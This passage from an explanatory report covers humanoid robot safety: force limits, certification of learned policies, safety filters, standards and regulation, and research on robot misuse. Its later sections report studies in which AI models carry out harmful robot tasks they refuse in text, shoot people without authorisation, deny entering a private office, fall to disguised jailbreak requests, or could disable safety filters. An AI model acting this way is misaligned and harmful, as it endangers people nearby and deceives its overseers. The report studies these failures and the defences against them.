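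Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then stops in 0.3 seconds. In that half second, a person walking towards it covers 0.8 metres and the arm moves 0.35 metres, so the minimum distance is about 1.2 metres. A humanoid walking at the same speed as the arm needs longer, because it is safe only once it has stopped and sat down. If it also reacts in 0.2 seconds, stops walking within another second and is seated a second after that, the person covers 3.5 metres and the robot 0.7. The minimum distance is then 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of many warehouse aisles. In a busy building, people would come that close so often that a robot following this rule would be seated for much of the day.

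The remaining option is to allow contact but limit its force. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits for each part of the body. These are now part of the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, *Robotics. Safety requirements* (2025). For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps the person against something and 280 newtons for a brief bump.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

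*F* = *v* × √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*R + 1/*m*H

Here *F* is the peak force, *v* is the speed at which the robot and the person meet, and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. *m*R is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass that the person feels at the point of contact, and *m*H is the effective mass of the body part. Doubling the speed doubles the force. Quadrupling *μ* has the same effect, so a heavy robot has to move more slowly than a light one. These are the highest speeds that the specification's values allow for a brief bump:

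| Body part hit | Limit on force | Robot part with an effective mass of 5 kg | 20 kg | 60 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 0.84 m/s | 0.48 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 1.04 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 1.40 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 1.33 m/s |

The robot's mass hardly affects the limit for the hand, because a hand weighs so little that the blow pushes it aside. The specification allows no bumps to the head, so designers must prevent them. That is easier for an arm on a low table than for a humanoid whose hands work at the height of people's faces.

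A falling robot far exceeds these limits. If a 60-kilogram robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a stiff rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. The effective mass at the end of such a rod is a third of the total, or 20 kilograms, and for that mass the head's speed is about 15 times what the chest limit allows.

By the same formula, the force given in reports of the Xinjiang kick may also be too low. Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons, which is only the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest. If the robot's leg had an effective mass of 3 kilograms and was moving at 3 metres per second, the peak force on the boy's abdomen would have been nearly 500 newtons, more than twice the limit. That limit is for adults and would be too high for a small child.

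### Why a learned policy doesn't fit this scheme

All these protections depend on safety functions, which are parts of a machine, such as an emergency stop, whose only job is to prevent injury. Engineers specify exactly what each safety function must do, list the ways each component can fail, and calculate how often a dangerous failure will happen. An independent body can then check the calculation. Many safety functions on industrial robots must meet Performance Level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

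Nobody can do the same for a learned policy. Its specification would have to cover every room, object and person the robot might encounter, and engineers train a network largely because they can't write that down. They also can't list the ways the policy can fail, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters that have no separate functions to inspect.

Good results in familiar conditions are weak evidence of how a policy will perform in unfamiliar ones. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. The leading policy on RoboDojo similarly failed when scenes were altered. These tests measured whether the robot finished its task, and most failures to finish a task hurt nobody. But a policy that no longer recognises its surroundings can also make the robot move in unexpected ways.

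Engineers often make safety equipment more reliable by duplicating parts, since two switches rarely fail at the same time. This doesn't work with two copies of a network, which would make the same mistake on the same image. Two differently trained networks are better, but they may still share a weakness if they learned from similar data.

Retraining adds another problem, because its effects on other tasks are hard to predict without testing. Fine-tuning a policy to fold towels, for example, changes parameters that it also uses to carry a knife. In a conventional program, engineers can work out which functions a one-line change affects.

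### Three million hours

If analysis can't establish that a policy is safe, the alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, an evaluator needs this chance to be at most 5%, so *T* must be at least 3.0/*λ*. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation by one robot. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to 4.7 million hours.

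| Test without a dangerous failure | Robot-hours | Failure rate it rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As long as Figure's project at BMW | 1,250 | One per 420 hours |
| One robot, day and night for a year | 8,760 | One per 2,900 hours |
| 100 robots for a year, 20 hours a day | 730,000 | One per 240,000 hours |
| 1,000 robots for 150 days, 20 hours a day | 3,000,000 | One per million hours |

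A large company could manage the last of these. Figure's chief executive, quoted in Modern Robotics & A.I., says it has "well over a thousand" robots. But the result applies only to the version of the policy tested, and only in similar conditions. A company that released a new version every month would need about 4,100 robots working around the clock to complete one test before the next release. Hours in a fenced factory would also be weak evidence of safety in a home with a toddler.

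Simulation can add hours of testing cheaply and is good at reproducing rare events, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf. But it can leave out hazards that its designers didn't think of, and it is least realistic for physical contact, which is how many injuries would happen.

A robot needs far less testing if its policy doesn't have to be safe on its own. Suppose the policy issues a dangerous command once per 100 hours, and a separate safety function fails to block one such command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once per million hours. Testing the policy against the 1-in-100-hours rate takes 300 hours without a dangerous command. To test the safety function, engineers give it dangerous commands in 30,000 staged emergencies, and it must block every one. At one a minute, that takes 500 hours. Together, the tests take 800 hours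 instead of three million, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. After an update to the policy, engineers would have to repeat only the 300-hour test.

The weak point is the assumption that the policy and the safety function fail independently. If both use the same cameras, glare that confuses the policy may also keep the safety function from detecting a person. The staged emergencies must also resemble real ones, so engineers need to know roughly what kinds of mistake the policy makes.

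### Safety functions around the network

Agility Robotics has described how it built up such protection for its humanoid, Digit. Until the third generation, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if the connection failed, the robot fell over, which created a new risk. The next version had a separate safety computer on board that could step in if the main control system made a bad decision. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* acknowledges that even this did not guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind barriers.

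The safety computer meets Performance Level d, according to The Robot Report. It also changed Digit's stop to category 1, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and cuts the power only once it is at rest, unlike a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately. A balancing robot needs this kind of stop, but the safety function then depends on working motors, a charged battery and a functioning balance controller. A loose power cable that would safely stop an ordinary arm would therefore make a humanoid fall.

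Digit 5, unveiled by Agility Robotics in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how it continuously looks for people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. A supervisor can also halt it with a hand-held control, and sensors around the building can extend its view beyond its own cameras. It is due to ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026).

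Brooks predicted in 2025 that no humanoid robot would be certified to work in areas shared with people until someone invented a much safer way for it to walk. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could leave its enclosure. The company is still roughly on schedule, but the evidence for this is an announcement, not a safety certificate. Its Digit 5 robot is also supposed to share a space with people only at a safe distance, whereas a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them and take their weight.

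Digit 5 detects people with a learned network, so part of its safety system is itself learned. This is still an improvement, because the network's job is much simpler than a policy's. Evaluators can specify what counts as detecting a person within a given distance and collect test cases with different clothes, postures and lighting. Agility Robotics says standards for such uses of AI should require makers to measure how often the models fail and to keep monitoring them in service for unanticipated conditions. But it doesn't give a miss rate or a false alarm rate for Digit's own detector.

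A large fleet would need a very low miss rate. If 500 robots each encounter people 100 times a day and the detector misses one encounter in 10,000, the fleet misses five a day. Most would end harmlessly because the person would usually see the robot, but a miss would probably injure someone before long.

### Filters, failure detectors and controlled falls

Stopping the robot whenever a person comes close is safe but wastes time. A less drastic option is a safety filter between the policy and the motors, which lets safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

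Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is a number that stays positive as long as the robot is in a safe state. The filter allows *h* to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Let *h* be the distance between a robot's hand and a person, minus a minimum of 0.5 metres, and let *α* be 2 per second. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the hand may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 0.6 metres it is 0.2. If the policy commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter cuts the speed to 1. If the person is also walking towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second, the hand may approach at only 0.2, because the limit applies to their combined speed. If the person keeps walking until the distance is 0.6 metres, the hand has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second.

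This method comes with a mathematical proof that the hand never gets closer than half a metre to the person, whatever the policy commands, so the proof still holds after the policy is retrained. But it assumes that the sensors locate the person correctly, that the robot moves as its model predicts, and that it can always carry out the correction. A fixed arm can usually retreat, whereas a humanoid that pulls its arm back quickly also shifts its weight, which may make it fall. Engineers then have to include balance in the definition of *h*, which makes a safe command harder to find and the proof harder to obtain.

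A filter also prevents only the dangers its designers defined. A filter that measures distance will keep a robot's hand away from a child, but will not stop the robot from leaving a pan of hot oil at the edge of the stove. Household robots could do a lot of harm of this kind without moving fast or touching anyone.

Failure detectors are meant to catch some of what filters miss. They monitor the robot for signs that an attempt is going wrong, such as unusual activity inside the network or successive chunks of actions that contradict one another. Engineers choose a threshold above which the robot stops or calls for help. Lowering the threshold catches more real failures but causes more false alarms.

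Even a good failure detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts a day and fails ten times. The detector catches nine of the failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of the successful attempts, or about 50 times a day, so more than five in six of its alarms are false. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take up 100 minutes a day. Raising the alarm threshold might reduce false alarms to ten a day, but the detector might then catch only six of the ten failures.

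Conformal prediction can set a detector's warning threshold so that, on average, false alarms occur in no more than a chosen share of successful attempts. Engineers run the robot many times, record the highest warning score in each successful run and, for a 5% false-alarm rate, place the threshold just above about 95% of those scores. The limit on false alarms holds only if later runs resemble the recorded ones. In an unfamiliar house, the scores may all be higher, and the robot may stop constantly. The method also doesn't limit missed failures, because the threshold is based only on successful runs. Such a detector is useful for deciding when a robot should ask for help, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than a certified limit on speed.

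Some falls will still happen, so designers also try to make them less harmful. If a 60-kilogram robot can bend its knees and lower its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres under control, the remaining drop releases 44% less energy, though the roughly 290 joules left are still far too much for anyone underneath. The robot can also turn away from people, fold in its arms and drop what it is holding, if that is safe. It has about a second to react. Padding and lighter limbs help at any point in the fall, even when the power has failed.

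*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety of this kind, while far fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. This gap is serious because a safety function offers little protection if an attacker can switch it off.

### Standards that assume a stable machine

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, writes that most robot safety standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing. BSI explains that three of the standards leave gaps for a humanoid in a factory. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving about. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in places such as homes, but doesn't apply to factories.

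A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which would mean publication in mid-2028. The standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage at which national experts comment.

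| Rule | What it covers | Status | What it leaves open for humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | New edition in 2025 | Walking and balance |
| ISO 13482 | Robots that assist people, including at home | First published in 2014 | Learned policies, which it predates |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Draft, due around 2028 | Homes, shops and public events |
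| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Detailed requirements for balancing robots |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in sensitive uses and in some products' safety functions | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | How it will fit with the machinery rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defective products, including software | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 | Safety before an injury happens |

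The draft would not apply to the places where the documented injuries happened. ISO limits it to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access, so it would not cover a martial arts show at an amusement park. It also excludes robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control. Yet the recent growth in humanoid shipments came mainly from places open to the public. Starting with factories makes sense, because employers can train workers and mark out zones, but it leaves children at public events with the least protection.

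### Regulation and liability

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. In the EU they have more force, because a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. DIN, the German standards body, lists January 2026 as the start of work on a European version of ISO 25785-1. If the standard arrives in 2028, makers of humanoids will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation for more than a year without it. They can make their own safety case instead, but this takes more work and the result is harder to predict.

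Under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function must be assessed by an outside body. The maker can't simply declare that it complies. A policy that only folds towels wouldn't trigger this rule, but a learned detector of people might. It is open to argument whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as "self-evolving". The rule favours the separation that engineers want anyway, with a learned policy for the task and simple, conventional functions for safety.

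Under the regulation, a digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and that creates a new hazard requiring new protection, can count as a substantial modification. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. This could apply to a customer who fine-tunes a robot's policy for a new job. The manufacturer can avoid reassessment by covering planned updates in the original assessment, but the effects of retraining are hard to assess in advance.

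The United States has no comparable law for humanoids. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and customers often demand compliance with voluntary standards. Agility Robotics reports bipartisan efforts in Congress towards regulation similar to Europe's. The company has already invested heavily in safety, so it would gain from rules that oblige its competitors to do the same, though that doesn't make the rules a bad idea. Agility is probably right that incidents in which robots struck people at public events point to neglected safety design.

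In China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards in early 2026, with a section on safety and ethics. The framework lists the standards that China intends to write but does not set limits on force or speed. Its effect on machines like the G1 will depend on how soon the detailed standards follow and whether they become compulsory.

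Liability law applies after an injury, but it can influence designs earlier because companies want to avoid paying damages. Under the new EU directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. Software counts as a product, and a maker remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. Proving a defect in a network with billions of parameters could be impossible for an ordinary person, so when proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, a court may presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. It may also presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence.

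These rules give makers a strong reason to record what the robot sensed, which version of the policy was running and whether a safety function activated. The same records would help with the testing burden by showing which hours were free of failures. In a home, however, they may include months of video of the family.

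## Can a robot refuse a harmful request, and can it be misused?

A robot can put a plastic bowl on a hot stove slowly, precisely and without going near anyone, and the bowl will still melt and may catch fire. A 200-gram bowl presses on the stove with about 2 newtons, far below the 140 newtons allowed against a trapped person's chest. The same movement would be harmless on a cold stove. Force limits and distance filters can't distinguish the two cases, because the danger comes from what the objects are and what happens to them afterwards.

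Roboticists call the avoidance of such mistakes semantic safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robot model, describes it as following countless commonsense constraints. Engineers can't list them all. A home with 1,000 kinds of object has almost 500,000 possible pairs, and only some, such as bleach and an open bowl of salad, are dangerous together. Developers therefore hope to rely on general AI models, which have learned about burns, poisons and fires from text. The robot also has to use this knowledge when a person asks for something harmful, by mistake or on purpose.

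### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first one and used it to test whether a constitution, or written list of rules, improves a model's answers. The team had AI models generate rules against specific undesirable situations and summarise them, rather than writing abstract laws. Software then amended the rules, which raised one constitution's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, still leaving about one judgement in five wrong. Amendments can help because simple rules are often too broad, such as "Never pick up a knife", which would stop a robot from cooking.

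The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark takes some of its questions from real injury reports. In one report, a three-year-old boy had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes turning such reports into realistic images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. A model has to recognise the risk and decide when to step in. Other questions test whether the model stays within a particular robot's limits, such as how much the robot may lift. Training models to reason in writing about these limits improved their scores.

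A model can pass such a test and still act unsafely. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks for Google DeepMind's VLAs, can watch a video and identify when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that its timing is off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels almost a metre in that time. The model could therefore correctly classify an overflowing cup as dangerous and still stop pouring too late.

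Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing action. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to a VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. This is useful, but according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, person detection is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

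### Refusing in words but not in action

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between what models say and what they do. They gave seven general models five harmful tasks for a two-armed robot: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a lithium power bank in water, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, which produces toxic gas. Some instructions sounded ordinary. For example, the one for the burner mentioned only "the can". They presented the same tasks to each model in several ways, using a simulated robot.

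| What the model did | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gave a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Described its plan in text, after hearing that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote a program for the robot, without images | 25% |
| Saw camera images and commanded gripper positions | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Saw camera images and commanded joint angles | 19% |

Results on a real robot were similar. Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they commanded gripper positions. Three of these models also commanded joint angles, and refused 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text but refused none of its trials on the real robot.

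Failing to recognize objects in images explains only part of the drop in refusals. Two models described the doll as something like a white bag. But the models that wrote programs used no images, and giving the other models a list of the objects didn't help. With that list, the models refused to plan the power-bank task in 68 of 70 text samples, yet none refused it when controlling the robot.

The models often seem to act without accounting for the consequences. In 174 real trials in which they agreed to heat the can, they never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models cite these hazards in text. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaning liquids in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix them in 18 of those 21.

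The models responded differently to the request to stab a doll. Both Claude models always explained in text how to do it, but on the real robot, the four models other than the two Sol models refused in 70 of 78 trials. About half of the refusals made before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real baby. That caution is sensible, but a clearer camera image could remove the doubt behind it. Stabbing a doll also harms nobody, so this task is a weaker test of safety than the tasks involving the burner or the chemicals.

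Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task, so the exact percentages may not hold for other requests. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found a drop when they tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in text but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so they don't show how often a household robot would do this.

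### Does training on movement weaken refusals?

A VLA starts from an image-and-text model that may have learned to refuse some requests, but it then learns to copy teleoperators, who carry out every instruction they receive. If the recordings of their work contain no refusals, the policy has none to copy. A policy that outputs only movements also can't explain an objection, so it has to refuse by keeping still or doing something harmless.

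*HazardArena* (2026) tested π0 on a real arm, using groups of tasks that each paired two safe instructions with a similar unsafe one, such as handing a baby something dangerous instead of something harmless. After fine-tuning on safe tasks alone, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe instructions and 39.6% of the unsafe ones, so the skills it learned from safe tasks mostly carried over to unsafe ones. When the fine-tuning also included examples of refusal, π0 completed 47.4% of the safe instructions and 0.4% of the unsafe ones.

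This doesn't prove that training on movement erased earlier refusals, because π0's starting model couldn't control an arm, so there is no baseline for comparison. The general models that Sun and colleagues tested had not been fine-tuned on movement data for their robot, yet they still stopped refusing once they controlled it. Models can therefore stop refusing without such training, though it may add to the problem. *HazardArena* is more encouraging about the remedy, since refusal training didn't reduce performance on safe tasks. The training would be more valuable if the refusals also extended to kinds of hazard it didn't cover.

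A robot's clumsiness can also look like refusal. In *HazardArena*, a robot sometimes began a dangerous mixing task and failed only because it lost its grip. Better dexterity would remove this accidental protection. If a policy like the safe-only version of π0 improved until it completed 95% of safe tasks, and the ratio between safe and unsafe completions stayed the same, it would complete about 82% of the unsafe ones.

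Some policies refuse to start a prohibited task but continue one already under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found this in several VLAs when they took control of a robot that was already holding the object. Cutting the motion short could make the robot drop a bottle, so the paper's method, SAFI, trains the policy to keep holding it. In a set of simulated tasks, SAFI kept the completion of prohibited tasks low with no recorded drops or falls. Household robots would often need to stop safely partway through a task, for example when a child walks into the kitchen after the robot has picked up a pan. General models seem to be poor at this too, since only 12 of the 214 refusals on Sun's real robot came after the task had started.

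### Defences against deliberate misuse

People have persuaded robots directed by language models to do harmful things. One defence is to check the model's plan before the robot carries it out. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a second language model, which never receives the user's request. This second model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings, and conventional software changes any plan that would break them. The share of harmful plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to under 2.5%.

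Developers can also train the model itself to resist harmful requests. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 along with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of harmful requests disguised as routine tasks. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains hundreds of requests and that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the same figures but says the company did not identify the 99.5% as a score on this benchmark. Either way, the 99.5% is for Argon, a general model, not for the VLA that moves the robot.

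Going from 82% to 99.5% cuts successful attacks by a factor of 36. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 attempts would give them an even chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting repeated attempts, or alerting the owner after the first few, would therefore make the same model much safer.

Clear-cut rules don't need a model's judgement. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) compared four language models directing a humanoid robot in 40 sessions, with five safety rules based on thresholds. How well they kept the rules depended mainly on the model family. Most couldn't work out how far to reduce the robot's speed, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did so consistently. The study recommends fixed code for such limits. The model would then handle rules that depend on meaning, such as not handing someone a tool blade first, but the study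 did not test rules of this kind.

### Hacked robots and watched homes

An attacker who takes over a robot's computer can control the robot even if its model would refuse the request. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including the G1. IEEE Spectrum reported that the flaw gave an attacker within range complete control, and that one infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May and said the company stopped replying in July. After they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out in updates. Also in September, the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was sending data about itself to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user.

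Tampering can also happen before a robot leaves the factory. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes studies in which corrupted fine-tuning data caused harmful behaviour in a model. Companies that buy training recordings from thousands of strangers therefore have to check the recordings for sabotage as well as quality.

A home robot can compromise privacy even if nobody hacks it. 1X, which makes the Neo humanoid, offers owners a remote operator for chores the robot can't do alone, and the operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. The company says owners approve these sessions, can put rooms off-limits and can have people blurred. These controls help, but the room limits and blurring depend on software recognising rooms and people correctly, and a blurred person may still be identifiable from the home.

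In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through contractors who labelled data for AI training. The maker, iRobot, said the people in the test homes had agreed to share data, and it ended its relationship with the contractor. A humanoid's cameras would capture far more, because they are at head height and the robot opens drawers and cupboards.

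Running the policy on the robot's own computer would help protect privacy. Google DeepMind's smallest VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, works without an internet connection, so the robot can move without sending out video. But the makers with the best reasons to protect customers' privacy also want recordings from homes, because they lack this training data.

### One policy in thousands of robots

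Ten thousand robots with the same policy may all make the same mistake, whereas ten thousand human cleaners make different ones. If a shop starts selling dishwasher tablets in a packet that the policy misidentifies as sweets, every robot that unpacks one could put the tablets in the sweet jar. Some of the failures in Sun's tests were this consistent. The two Sol models did not refuse in any of their 201 real trials.

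A faulty update could spread just as widely. If it caused one accident per 1,000 robot-hours, a test fleet of ten robots would run for an average of 100 hours before the first accident. A fleet of 10,000 would average ten accidents an hour, or 60 in total if engineers took six hours to withdraw the update. Sending it to 100 robots first would reduce the expected number of accidents in those six hours to 0.6.

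When robots share a policy, engineers can also correct a fault in all of them at once, which nobody can do with human workers. But anyone who could send a false update over the same connection could control the whole fleet. A disguised harmful request that works on one robot will also probably work on every robot with the same model, so the chance that somebody finds such a request matters more than the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

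Models that can control many kinds of robot widen the problem. Parada reports that On-Device 2 typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. If several manufacturers build on the same model, a customer who buys robots from two of them may still be relying on one model's judgement.

### Would a more capable model be safer?

Better general models should prevent many accidents. A model that recognises a pressurised can and accounts for the danger of heat won't put the can on a burner by mistake. Argon also resists disguised requests much better than ER 2. Some evidence suggests that newer models show more restraint. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated armed robot whose only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while the newer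 GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

The pattern isn't reliable, however. In 20 of 30 runs, Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month as the test, shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. Nobody had authorised the delivery robot to make that choice, though some people would defend it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also never fired at people, but a model that never does so in 30 runs could still do so up to about 10% of the time.

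Skill can also increase risk, because a robot that does more has more opportunities to cause harm. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that improved the instructions they used to control a simulated robot. All seven unsafe episodes in the reported tests came from improved versions. In each, the back of a finger touched something it shouldn't have, because the software reported only the position of the fingertip. The original version had none, partly because it more often used up its limited number of requests and so grasped less. The agent needed a better sensor or a larger safety margin, since being more intelligent wouldn't have let it locate the back of the finger.

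The most worrying failures are those in which the model understands what it is doing. In the tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better perception wouldn't prevent such denials and might make them more convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll in three real trials and stabbed it anyway. These tests show that faults familiar from chatbots, such as dishonesty, can persist when the model controls a robot. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users don't want, but the tests don't show that either model had a lasting aim of its own.

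A misaligned model could do more damage with capable hands than with clumsy ones. It might also try to get round its safeguards. General models already write programs for robots, and one could switch off the safety filter if it had access to the computer running it. Engineers can prevent this by putting speed limits and emergency stops on separate hardware that the model can't reprogram, but this hardware can't detect a false report about what the robot has done.
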